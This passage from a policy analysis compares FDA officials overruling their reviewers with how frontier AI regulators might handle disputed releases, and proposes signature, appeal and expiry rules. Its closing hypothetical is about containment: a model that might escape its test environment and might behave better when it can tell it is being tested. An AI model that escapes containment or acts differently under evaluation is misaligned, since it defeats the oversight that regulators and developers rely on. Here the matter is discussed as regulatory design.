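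The comparison does not show that overriding reviewers is safe. The disputed group contains all 42 drugs with any disagreement, including those where staff differed only over the label. Disputed drugs were also more likely to carry a boxed warning from the start (47.7 percent compared with 31.1). Eadie and colleagues suggest that arguments during the review led the FDA to act early, leaving less to add later. If so, the reviewers' objections made the drugs safer because officials partly listened to them.

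Safety actions also cannot show whether a drug works, which was the main question for eteplirsen, aducanumab and Elevidys. A harmless drug with no effect would have a perfect safety record. When few people take a drug, as with aducanumab, the FDA has little chance to discover rare harms.

### The cases side by side

The table includes the 2026 approval of Replimune's RP1 as a contrast to aducanumab. "None on record" means that no formal appeal by FDA staff has become public.

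| Decision | Who departed from whom | Direction | Written reason | Appeal or challenge | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B, 2004 | CDER's acting director, from both review offices, their superior and a 23–4 committee vote | Refuse | Letter: too little data on girls under 16 | GAO inquiry, lawsuit | A later study found that girls of 12 to 17 understood the label as well as adults |
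| Plan B One-Step, 2011 | Health secretary, from the commissioner | Refuse | Public statement: no data on the youngest girls | Lawsuit | Court ordered sale at all ages in 2013 |
| Eteplirsen, 2016 | CDER's director, from the review team and every manager in between | Approve | Memo: slightly more dystrophin was reasonably likely to help | Appeal to the agency's board; the commissioner deferred to the director | Its own trial is unfinished; a trial of two similar drugs missed its goal |
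| Hydroxychloroquine, 2020 | No override on record; the president had pressed for the drug | Authorize | FDA memo: may be effective | None on record | Large trial found no benefit; FDA revoked the authorization |
| Convalescent plasma, 2020 | No override on record in the FDA; NIH officials objected | Authorize | Reviewer's memo: may be effective | None on record | Most large trials found no benefit in hospitalized patients with normal immune systems |
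| Aducanumab, 2021 | CDER's leaders, from the statisticians and the committee | Approve | Memo: less plaque was reasonably likely to help | House investigation | Biogen ended the confirmatory trial; a similar drug slowed decline |
| COVID-19 boosters for all adults, 2021 | FDA leaders, from a 16–2 committee vote and the vaccine office's two heads | Widen | FDA statement: no new questions for the committee | Article in *The Lancet* | Short-term protection clear; benefit to healthy young men harder to judge |
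| Elevidys, 2023 and 2024 | CBER's director, from three review teams | Approve, then widen | Two memos | None on record | Trial missed its main goal; two patients died; FDA narrowed the use |
| COVID-19 vaccines, 2025 | CBER's director, from the review teams | Narrow | Override memos | None on record | First required trial report due in January 2027 |
| Moderna's flu vaccine, 2026 | CBER's director, reportedly from the vaccine office | Refuse to review | Letter: wrong comparison vaccine | Company objected; FDA reversed itself in about two weeks | 9–0 committee vote, then approval |
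| Tzield, 2026 | CDER's acting director, from a unanimous review team | Withhold approval | None | None on record; her successor approved it | Confirmatory results expected in 2028 |
| RP1, 2026 | Two offices, from the clinical team below them | Approve | Memo citing the committee's 10–3 vote | None on record | Trial report due in 2031 |

Officials mostly leaned toward approval when patients were dying or during an emergency, and toward refusal when the product was for healthy people, as contraceptives and vaccines are. Boosters are an exception, since officials widened their use among healthy adults, and so is Tzield, which treats children who are already ill. Officials may have given more weight than reviewers did to the desperation of sick patients and the risks to healthy people. But contraceptives and vaccines are also the most politically contested products in the table, so politics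 could also explain the pattern.

Nearly all the decisions in favor of a product relied on accelerated approval or an EUA, whose loosely worded standards give officials the most discretion. The exception is the traditional approval that Peter Marks granted Elevidys in 2024 for patients who could walk.

In several cases, including Plan B in 2004, eteplirsen, the boosters and Tzield, officials settled on an answer before staff finished their reviews.

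The FDA's own appeal process reversed none of these decisions. Ellis Unger used it for eteplirsen and lost, and no other staff appeal is on record. Decisions were instead undone by a court (Plan B), a large trial (hydroxychloroquine), patient deaths (part of the Elevidys approval), a company's objections (the flu vaccine) and the removal of the official involved (Tzield). Medicare also limited the use of aducanumab without affecting its approval. Written dissents in the file still helped people who later challenged a decision, as when a judge relied on the Plan B reviews.

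So far, no official in these cases has clearly been proved right against a united review team. Aducanumab comes closest, because later drugs strengthened the case for removing amyloid, but there the officials were choosing between two groups of reviewers. Good short-term data also supported widening booster eligibility. Reviewers can be wrong too, as when an FDA reviewer supported authorizing plasma. The sample favors the reviewers, because when an official overrules staff and turns out to be right, there may be no lawsuit or investigation, and outsiders may never hear of it.

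### Why officials should be able to overrule

Reviewers are unelected experts, and their decisions involve more than evidence. *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*, from the Federation of American Scientists, draws on interviews with 30 current and former advisory committee members. One member told the federation, "These are not decisions about evidence only. Ever." The member was asking the FDA to be open about its reasons, but the same point is why an accountable official should have the last word. Some people want more control from above. Issues & Insights (2019) argued in an opinion piece that the agency needed "adult supervision", citing a warning letter to a Massachusetts bakery that had listed "love" as an ingredient.

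This argument works only when people can see who made the decision and why. They could when Kathleen Sebelius publicly overruled the commissioner in 2011, but not when Tracy Beth Høeg held up Tzield. Congress could demand explanations, but Roll Call's *Top down approach has Congress AWOL on FDA, experts say* (2026) quotes an expert who blamed partisanship for the lack of a concerted effort to question political appointees. Republicans were pressing the agency about the abortion drug mifepristone, while Democrats wanted an investigation of its new approval program.

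Janet Woodcock and Marks relied more on urgency, because boys with Duchenne lose muscle while they wait for a better trial. Woodcock also thought regulators were too cautious by habit. Forrest and colleagues describe a related theory from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argues that the FDA protects its reputation and so is especially careful where approving a harmful drug would badly damage that reputation.

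In the first year after a committee vote, the FDA was usually stricter than its advisers, which offers some support for the view that its reviewers are the cautious ones. But the whole agency made those decisions, leaders included, so they can't show that the reviewers were more cautious than the leaders. Prasad and Høeg were more cautious than their staff. There is also reason to be wary of an official who hurries a review. Carpenter and colleagues found in 2012 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to need serious warnings or withdrawal later, though their finding concerns deadlines, not overrides.

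A center director can also see whether one division is asking for much more than another. Senator Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the Senate health committee, complained in a February 2026 report that companies face a "reviewer lottery" (quoted in BioSpace, *Cassidy Names Areas of Improvement for FDA's Regulatory 'Black Box'*). He also saw a gap between senior officials' "forward leaning rhetoric" and "cautious reviewer practice" (Newsmax, *Sen. Cassidy Unveils Plan for Modernizing FDA*, 2026).

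There is good evidence that the FDA is inconsistent in hard cases. *Review highlights lack of consistency in FDA's 'close call' approvals* (Schneider, 2021) describes research by Perrine Janiaud and colleagues on 22 drugs that the FDA first refused for lack of proven benefit and later approved. Seven of the companies had supplied no new information. Some decisions changed when a different division took over the drug. No decision memo referred to the reasoning in an earlier approval, and in two cases the company had to remind the agency of its own past decisions. The researchers, some of them FDA staff, proposed a searchable database of decisions that would work somewhat like case law.

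Overrides may not make the agency more consistent, though. If later officials must treat an override as precedent, one exception can lower the standard for a whole disease, and Sarepta cited the eteplirsen approval when arguing for Elevidys. Leaders can also be unpredictable. BioSpace notes that the FDA refused bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, after Prasad reportedly intervened in the review.

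### What overrides can damage

Judge Edward Korman's main complaint about Plan B was that officials had passed off a political choice as a scientific one. Former commissioners have made the same complaint about later administrations. In 2020 seven of them accused Trump's officials of interfering with the agency and putting trust in a coronavirus vaccine at risk, according to The Washington Post's *Seven former FDA commissioners accuse Trump administration of undermining the agency*. They objected to Alex Azar's decision to sign the agency's rules himself and to the president's threat to reject its vaccine guidance.

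Twelve former commissioners protested again after Prasad sent his staff a memo in 2025 proposing a stricter approach to vaccines. According to Califf, von Eschenbach and colleagues (2025), in *A Threat to Evidence-Based Vaccine Policy and Public Health Security*, Prasad called it "unethical" and "illegal" for FDA scientists to take their concerns to outsiders, and told staff who disagreed with the new framework to "submit your resignation letters". They argued that he was reinterpreting selected evidence and breaking with the agency's usual way of making policy. They were not objecting to overrides as such, since the signatories included Woodcock, who had overruled her reviewers on eteplirsen, and Califf, who had let her do it.

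The health department replied that criticism from officials who had "opposed raising the bar for vaccine science" showed it was on the right track, as quoted in News India Times' *A dozen former FDA commissioners condemn plan to tighten vaccine approvals*. Some allies of Robert F. Kennedy Jr. point out that former FDA leaders often join the boards of drug companies. That is fair to consider when judging the critics, but it doesn't answer their complaint about the memo. Forrest and colleagues found no study testing whether officials' moves into industry affect approvals.

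A memo like Prasad's could also make disagreement harder to measure. If staff fear for their jobs, fewer of them will put a dissent in the file, and researchers who count recorded disputes will see disagreement appear to fall. The Borio board worried about something similar in 2016, when hardly anyone commented on Woodcock's draft.

The Federation of American Scientists warns that overrides undermine staff expertise, lower morale and may reduce public trust. It wants the FDA to write its dispute guidance into regulation, make the recommended practices mandatory and bring in impartial outsiders for complex questions. It cites a 3D Communications survey in which 94 percent of more than 400 advisory committee members wanted the agency to have a process for explaining decisions that go against a committee. Forrest and colleagues believe that controversial approvals contributed to a decline in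 public trust, but trust also fell during the pandemic, and nobody has separated the causes.

The loss of people is easier to see, since FDA staff or outside advisers left during or after the disputes over Plan B, eteplirsen, aducanumab and the boosters. At a meeting in February 2026, Woodcock and Richard Pazdur, who had briefly run CDER the year before, said that staff no longer seemed protected from political interference, according to The Cancer Letter's *At Friends meeting, Pazdur, Woodcock lament FDA's failure to protect the agency*. They also worried about the loss of experienced people, as Precision Medicine Online's *Former FDA Officials Express Concerns Around Remaining Expertise, Political Influence at Agency* reports. Resignations don't show that those who left were right, and many people left the FDA in 2025 and 2026 for other reasons.

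### Proposals for an independent FDA

Former commissioners have long wanted to move the agency out of the health department. *Six Former FDA Chiefs Say It Should Be an Independent Agency* (Mukherjee, 2016) reports that six of them called for this at a conference in Aspen in June 2016, and that some wanted to give the FDA cabinet rank. AJMC's *Crafting an Independent FDA* quotes one complaining that 150 people stand between the commissioner and the president "and they all think they're your boss". Margaret Hamburg brought up Plan B. Jane Henney recalled that a trans fat decision she had signed took about eight years to become policy.

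In January 2019, seven former commissioners, who had served presidents from Reagan to Obama, formally proposed making the FDA independent. *Seven Former FDA Commissioners* (Califf, Hamburg and colleagues, 2019) argued that independence would promote consistent regulation based on science. BioSpace's *Seven Former FDA Commissioners Offer Reasons for Agency Independence* reported little agreement on how to achieve it.

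In Avalere Health's *FDA Reform*, Dan Troy, David Beier and another former federal official opposed making the FDA independent. They agreed that the health department and the White House budget office meddled too much, but thought separating the agency was too risky. Issues & Insights mentions another objection from former officials, that an independent FDA would not be bound by the Justice Department's policies.

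Making the FDA an independent agency would have changed fewer of these cases than supporters of the idea suggest. It would have removed Sebelius's power to overrule the FDA on Plan B in 2011, and it might have kept the budget office from holding up the vaccine guidance in 2020. But FDA officials themselves made the decisions on eteplirsen, aducanumab, Elevidys, Tzield and the 2025 vaccines, using powers that someone at an independent agency would still need to hold.

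The same is true of reducing the number of political appointees, which former FDA heads proposed to GAO after the pandemic, along with independence for the agency. The FDA had 5 appointees in 2016, 10 in 2020 and 3 in 2022, according to Pink Sheet's *How Can FDA Avoid Political Interference*. Woodcock and Marks were career officials, and Marks overruled his reviewers twice in the two years after the number fell to 3.

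Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner in 2020, supports giving commissioners a fixed term that does not follow the election calendar (Pink Sheet, *Hahn Urges Fixed Terms For US FDA Leaders*). Years earlier, Senator Kay Hagan drafted a bill with a six-year term (Pink Sheet, *FDA Reform Bill Would Give Commissioner Fixed Term, Add Review Board*). A fixed term would protect a commissioner only if the president could not end it early. Before Marty Makary resigned as commissioner, President Trump reportedly pressed him to approve flavored e-cigarettes after meeting executives from the tobacco company Reynolds American (Weixel 2026, *Next FDA chief to face similar headwinds after Makary's ouster*).

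No bill to make the whole FDA independent appears to have been introduced in Congress in 2025 or 2026. The closest is the Federal Food Administration Act, which Representative Rosa DeLauro and Senator Dick Durbin reintroduced on December 10, 2025. The House referred its version to committee the same day. The bill would move food oversight to a new agency but leave the drug and vaccine centers, and the officials who can overrule their reviewers, where they are now. Food Safety Magazine's *Bill to Create New U.S. Food Safety Agency Reintroduced* (2025) calls the new agency independent, but the House version's official title, listed in WTFVote's *To establish the Federal Food Administration* (2025), places it inside the health department.

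## What the cases imply for frontier AI regulators

As of December 2026, a company does not need government approval to release a frontier AI model in the European Union, the United States or Britain, whereas it needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug in the United States. Public bodies in all three places test models, and the European Commission can act against one it considers dangerous. Some of these bodies have political leaders above their technical staff, and several proposals would give a regulator some power over release.

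### Who can stop a model today

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

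The Commission has to build a case before it can do most of this. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, first sends a formal request for information and may evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. The first requests went out in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned safety, security and independent testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

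The EU AI Act gives the final decision to the Commission, whose members are politicians, so managers and commissioners above the AI Office's evaluators can reject their conclusions. The Commission also consults a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Like an FDA advisory committee, the panel gives advice that is not binding.

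In the United States, a small division of the Commerce Department tests AI models but cannot block their release. The division, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026).

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to* describes the center's condition in November. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute was filling in. The center had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some welcomed this because it might bring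 the center more influence and money, while critics feared that its findings "could be altered or muted" to suit the industry.

The closest thing to a federal check on AI models before release is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It tells agencies to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models count as "covered frontier models", in consultation with other officials. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it has no procedure for NSA staff who disagree with their director. The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August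 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

In October, President Trump added another body above the agencies, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, and the announcement did not specify its authority, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The force has 120 days to examine the risks and recommend a role for the federal government, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

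Six technology companies had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump days earlier. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they have promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and want an independent committee to meet by January 31, 2027 to judge whether they are complying. A separate Justice Department task force coordinates prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) mentions no power over releases.

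Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with developers' cooperation and cannot block their release either, though its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and their attorneys general can seek penalties. Neither state requires companies to get approval before releasing a model.

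| Body | Can it stop a release? | Who makes the decision | Who could overrule the technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | No approval step, but the Commission can restrict a model | The Commission | Managers in the AI Office and the Commission |
| CAISSI | No | The developer | Its acting director, the Commerce Department and possibly the White House |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | No | The director decides which models are "covered"; the developer decides on release | The director |
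| Super Intelligence Force | No stated power | The president and his staff | Not applicable, since it has no announced testing role |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | The developer | The institute's leaders and ministers |
| California and New York | No approval step; penalties afterwards | Courts, if the attorney general sues | The attorney general, by not suing |

Most of these bodies don't decide whether a model is released, so a leader who disagrees with an evaluator can only change the finding, delay it or keep it private. This is an inference from the bodies' powers, and none of them is known to have done so for a particular model. Such an intervention would be closer to Tracy Beth Høeg's unexplained hold on Tzield than to Janet Woodcock's published decision on eteplirsen, and outsiders might never learn that anyone had disagreed.

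The federal arrangement may change, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found no settled plan for AI legislation and suggested that states might move first.

### How far the FDA analogy holds

The idea of an FDA for AI briefly had support in the White House. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering a process under which models that might create security vulnerabilities would be released only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug", Fortune reported. The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by the think tank CSIS. The June executive order made testing voluntary.

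*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. Drawing on interviews with 20 experts, the institute found the models at least as complex and novel as the devices, and their risks potentially as severe. It recommended that developers prove safety to a regulator before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) also supports seriously considering approval regulation, but only after governments put several preconditions in place.

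Some FDA practices transfer well to AI regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the FDA's abilities grew through approval gates, the points at which a company must show evidence before going further. It suggests that an AI regulator begin with light approval requirements and strong transparency requirements, then tighten the approval requirements as it learns. An AI regulator could also adopt the FDA's layers of sign-off, with team leaders deciding on routine updates and more senior officials deciding on new kinds of model.

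AI regulators will face pressure from companies and politicians, as the FDA has. The institute warns that regulators may rely too much on industry where industry has most of the knowledge, much as the FDA's neurologists did when they wrote a joint briefing document with Biogen. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That may be good policy, but it means a company the center evaluates is helping to argue for the center's budget.

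The biggest difference between the FDA cases and frontier AI regulation is the evidence. In the eteplirsen dispute, Ellis Unger and Woodcock agreed on the final dystrophin measurements and argued about what they meant. AI evaluators do not yet agree on how to measure what they are evaluating. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that an evaluator who checks only whether an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

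The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* argues that FDA-style review works best for particular applications, because nobody can list every harm a base model might cause. The Ada Lovelace Institute answers that companies further down the supply chain cannot fix a risk that has already spread, so it wants an approval gate for the model itself and further gates for high-risk uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument is stronger for dangers that come from the model itself, such as skill at hacking, because a regulator can test for a named danger without listing all the others. AI Now's objection still applies to a general finding that a model is "safe", which no one could test.

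AI regulators also have very few reviewers. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). About 30 FDA scientists worked on the recommendation for Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine alone. In 2023, Britain's nuclear regulator had around 700 staff and its aviation regulator more than 1,000, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. A unit of 36 cannot easily form an independent second team for every dispute, and one resignation may remove the only person who understands a test.

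A review as long as the FDA's standard one, which takes 10 to 12 months, would take up most of an AI model's commercial life. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay published after Hassett's remark, contrasts AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months" with the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes from discovery to registration. That overstates the difference, because most of those years go into research and trials. The FDA's full internal appeal, at about 170 days, would take up 37 to 56 percent of a model's 10 to 15 months. Developers also update models between major releases, so a regulator could finish an appeal about a version that nobody uses any more.

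Finally, a regulator may not be able to undo a release. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy and run them. Under the AI Act, an open license doesn't exempt the developer of a model with systemic risk from its safety duties, as Arab 48 notes, but enforcing those duties after release would not retrieve every copy. Withdrawing a drug is far easier. Among the FDA cases, Elevidys comes closest to an irreversible release, because a boy who has had the infusion cannot have it removed.

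The essay's strongest argument is that regulatory caution can cause harm. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. Officials get blamed for drugs that harm people but rarely for drugs that arrive late, as Woodcock also argued. The essay adds that large companies can survive a slow process better than startups can, and that requiring approval for a system that generates speech may violate the First Amendment.

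A late AI model could likewise delay medical or security improvements, but the harm depends on what else is available. If several companies sell models of similar ability, holding one back for a month hurts users less than the essay assumes, although it may cost that company a great deal. The objection about startups is more serious, but a regulator could address much of it by reviewing only the most capable models. The essay's preferred alternative, voluntary testing with early access for cybersecurity defenders, is close to what the June order created. That arrangement gives the government information but no way to act on it if a developer disagrees.

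Regulators could also borrow from finance. AI Now suggests that the way financial regulators treat systemic risk may suit base models better than drug approval does, and Clayton has pointed to how financial regulators worked out risk models with industry. Supervisors could still be overruled, because in any of these systems they have superiors who may want a different answer.

### Who signs, and what they write first

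The rules proposed below are inferences from the FDA cases. No AI regulator has adopted them as a set, and no study has tested them. The cases mostly became public because someone objected, so they may make leaders look worse than they usually are.

A named official below the agency's head should sign each release decision, and a superior who changes it should sign the new one. This recommendation comes from the Tzield case, in which Høeg stopped an approval that was not hers to sign and left no document that anyone could appeal. The FDA's drug center already recommends a similar rule for formal appeals.

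Aducanumab is the counterexample, because the office with signing authority had favored approval from early on, and the statisticians who objected worked in another branch. An AI regulator could require two signatures, one from the team that dealt with the developer and one from evaluators who did not. Any dispute between them would go within days to the lowest official in charge of both.

Executive Order 14409 has the opposite arrangement for deciding which models are "covered". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, "a concentration of authority with no outside validation". She proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. Because these centers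 depend on the government and not on money from AI developers, they would be a better check on errors and industry influence than on a determined White House.

An override should not take effect until the official has given written reasons and the reviewers have responded. Vinay Prasad's memos on the COVID-19 vaccines let outsiders check his footnotes. But a memo alone is not enough, because Peter Marks's second memo on Elevidys misstated an effect size and his team had not reviewed it. A few days for comment would probably have caught the error. If the official misses the deadline for giving reasons, the reviewers' recommendation should stand, which would prevent a hold like the one on Tzield.

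The drawback is delay in an emergency. A regulator might need to let hospitals or power companies use a model immediately to defend themselves against an attack. An exception could allow named users access for 30 days, with written reasons required within two days. It would have to stay narrow, because the FDA's emergency authorization process left the most room for presidential pressure in 2020.

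Publishing AI evidence also carries a risk that publishing drug trial results does not, because a full account of how a model helped someone break into a network could help the next attacker. The regulator could publish its conclusion and reasoning, and send the dangerous details only to members of the legislature who are cleared to see them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye", and this approach would do that as far as security allows.

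### Release, refusal and recall

The FDA cases support different answers to whether it should be harder to overrule reviewers to allow a release than to block one. The deaths after Marks widened the use of Elevidys support a stricter rule for release. Plan B supports a stricter rule for refusal, because refusing it did real harm, though that harm was spread over the many people who went without it.

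A better rule would depend on whether a mistake could be reversed. If a leader wants to allow a developer to publish a model's weights, or to release a model that reviewers think might copy itself elsewhere, a mistake could be permanent, so an outside panel should have to agree that the evidence meets the published standard. If the model stays on the developer's servers and the dispute is about, say, the accuracy of its medical advice, the leader should only have to give written reasons, because the regulator can end access later.

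A refusal against the reviewers' advice could take effect immediately but lapse after 30 days unless the panel supported it. A similar limit would have forced Steven Galson to defend his Plan B decision to outsiders in the summer of 2004. The limit assumes that a panel can reach a judgment within 30 days, which may be unrealistic for a new kind of risk.

Elected governments should still have the last word, for the same reasons that favor overrides at the FDA. When the panel disagrees with the agency's head, the responsible minister could order the release publicly and in writing. Kathleen Sebelius did something similar in 2011, though she was blocking wider access to a drug, and it was clear that the decision was hers.

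### When leaders enter, and what an appeal can decide

Agency leaders should not announce a preferred outcome before the reviewers have signed their findings, as they did with eteplirsen and the COVID-19 boosters. But leaders can also do damage by staying out entirely. The split over aducanumab reached senior officials too late to settle before the advisory committee met. Leaders should learn of a serious disagreement as soon as it appears and make sure both sides see the same data. They could also set the standard of evidence in advance. In 2020, before any vaccine maker had results, the FDA published its expectation of two months of follow-up. An AI regulator might set a limit in advance on how often a model may escape its test environment.

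The regulator should log its contacts with the developer and with political offices about a pending review. After the aducanumab dispute, House investigators recommended that the FDA record its contacts with companies. An ordinary file might not show contacts like those through CAISI's reported informal line to the White House.

If a dispute continues, an appeal should examine its merits. At the FDA, a company can get a ruling on the merits, while the agency's own scientists can get only a review of whether the agency followed its process, and an AI regulator has no good reason to copy that difference.

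Appeals on substance can go wrong in how the question is framed and how the panel is chosen. The single question put to Replimune's committee combined the quality of the evidence with how much uncertainty to tolerate. An AI panel should decide only whether the evidence meets the published limit. The agency's leaders should decide how much risk to accept when they set that limit, because that is a political question. The EU's 60-member scientific panel could supply people for this kind of hearing, but the Commission would have to choose them by lot or by rule, because a leader who picks the members can choose people who will give the answer the leader wants.

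### Removal and follow-up dates

None of these rules would help much if a president could replace the official who applies them. Trump reportedly planned to fire Marty Makary over flavored vapes, and the director of the US AI center lasted only days in April. A fixed term that could end early only for a published cause would make such removals harder.

Tzield is a counterexample here too. The FDA approved the drug after Høeg's removal, so job protection would have preserved her hold on it. Protecting leaders' jobs also doesn't help reviewers when their own superior overrules them, as Marks did while he was a career official. The safer inference is that any job protection for leaders must come with deadlines and written reasons. Protection matters more for the technical staff, and an acting head should not be able to override them without the outside panel's support.

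Outside evaluators also need protection. According to the Associated Press, AI companies can limit independent evaluators' access and stop using them. Under the White House accord, the companies hire the auditors. A regulator could require a company that dismisses an evaluator to report the dismissal and the evaluator's findings within a few days.

When regulators allow a release against their reviewers' advice, they should also set a deadline for more evidence and a consequence for missing it. Eteplirsen's unfinished trial shows why. A prompt trial is not enough either, because Marks widened Elevidys's approval after its trial had missed its main goal. The deadline is therefore useful only if the permission expires on that date unless an official signs again.

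The hydroxychloroquine case shows that a temporary permission can end quickly and that wide use does not produce evidence by itself. A developer that gets approval for a disputed release should have to record and report failures, including near misses, from the first day. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends this for AI in general.

A lapse could harm businesses that had built products on the model, just as withdrawing a drug can harm patients who depend on it. The regulator could start by barring new customers and give existing ones time to switch to another model, unless the new evidence pointed to an immediate danger.

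### A disputed containment argument

Suppose a national AI agency has the power to approve releases and has copied the FDA's internal rules, with a commissioner at its head and center directors below. A developer applies to offer a new model to the public through its own servers. It submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Part of the safety case is a containment argument, the argument that the model will not escape the computer environment where it runs. The developer put the model in a test environment 500 times, and it never escaped.

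The reviewers reject the argument. With no escapes in 500 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent (roughly 3 divided by 500, at 95 percent confidence). If customers start 100,000 runs a day, that could mean up to 600 escapes a day. The reviewers also suspect that the model may behave differently when it can tell that it is in a test. The agency's head accepts their arithmetic but wants to approve the model. She argues that the developer's monitoring would stop an escape before it did harm, that competitors have released similar models, and that security teams need this one.

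Under the FDA's present rules, the commissioner can sign the approval the next day, because she keeps every power she delegates. The reviewers can put a dissent in the file, but they cannot use the center's urgent procedure against her, because the final decision in that procedure belongs to a center director, who ranks below her. The agency-level board hears appeals only from a center director's written decision, and it reports to her.

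If the center director signs instead, on day 1, the reviewers can't use the urgent procedure because the director has already ruled. They have until day 11 to file with the board, which has until day 71, and the head then has until day 101. By then the public has had the model for 100 days, the board has checked only the process, and the person who wanted the release makes the final decision.

The reviewers might start on day 0, before the director has ruled. The urgent procedure takes 50 business days, or about 70 calendar days, and the further appeal brings the total to 170. The head could still approve the model herself at any point during that time.

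The amended rules would produce this timetable, in calendar days:

| Day | Step under the amended rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | The review team and the separate evaluators sign their rejection, and the file closes to new arguments |
| 5 | The head gives the reviewers her written reasons for release; if she misses this date, the rejection stands |
| 10 | The reviewers answer in writing |
| 30 | Three outside experts, chosen by lot, report whether the evidence meets the published limit on escapes |
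| 33 | If the panel finds that it does, the head signs and publishes her reasons, the reviewers' answer and the panel's report |
| 40 | The release takes effect |
| 100 | The developer's follow-up evidence is due |
| 130 | The permission lapses unless the head signs again |

The stricter rule for irreversible decisions applies here even though the developer would keep the weights, because if the model escaped, it might run somewhere the developer couldn't switch it off. If the panel sides with the reviewers, the head cannot approve the model, but she could ask the minister to order its release. An order signed on day 33 with a 14-day notice period would take effect on day 47, and the later dates would be pushed back by a week.

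The most likely result may be that no dispute reaches the point of an override. Suppose the published limit is one escape in 10,000 runs. The developer would need about 30,000 clean runs to meet it, and because software can run the tests, it might finish them in days, which drug companies cannot do. But more runs would not resolve the reviewers' suspicion that the model behaves better in tests. The developer would need different evidence for that, such as tests in conditions that closely match real use, and the panel might reasonably decide that no one yet knows how to provide it.

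The 40 days are roughly a tenth of a model's commercial life if the essay's estimate of 10 to 15 months is right, but only disputed models would be delayed. In the 2011–2015 study, reviewers or managers disagreed over whether to approve about 7 percent of the new drugs. At that rate, the delay would average about three days across all models. AI reviewers might disagree far more often, though, because their methods are newer.

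An agency head determined to allow a release could still get around the amended rules by raising the published limit beforehand, hiring reviewers who agreed with her, or filling the panel's roster with people sympathetic to the industry. Each would take longer than signing a letter, and she would at least have to raise the limit in public. The roster is the weakest point, since few people understand containment testing and many of them work for the companies the agency would regulate.
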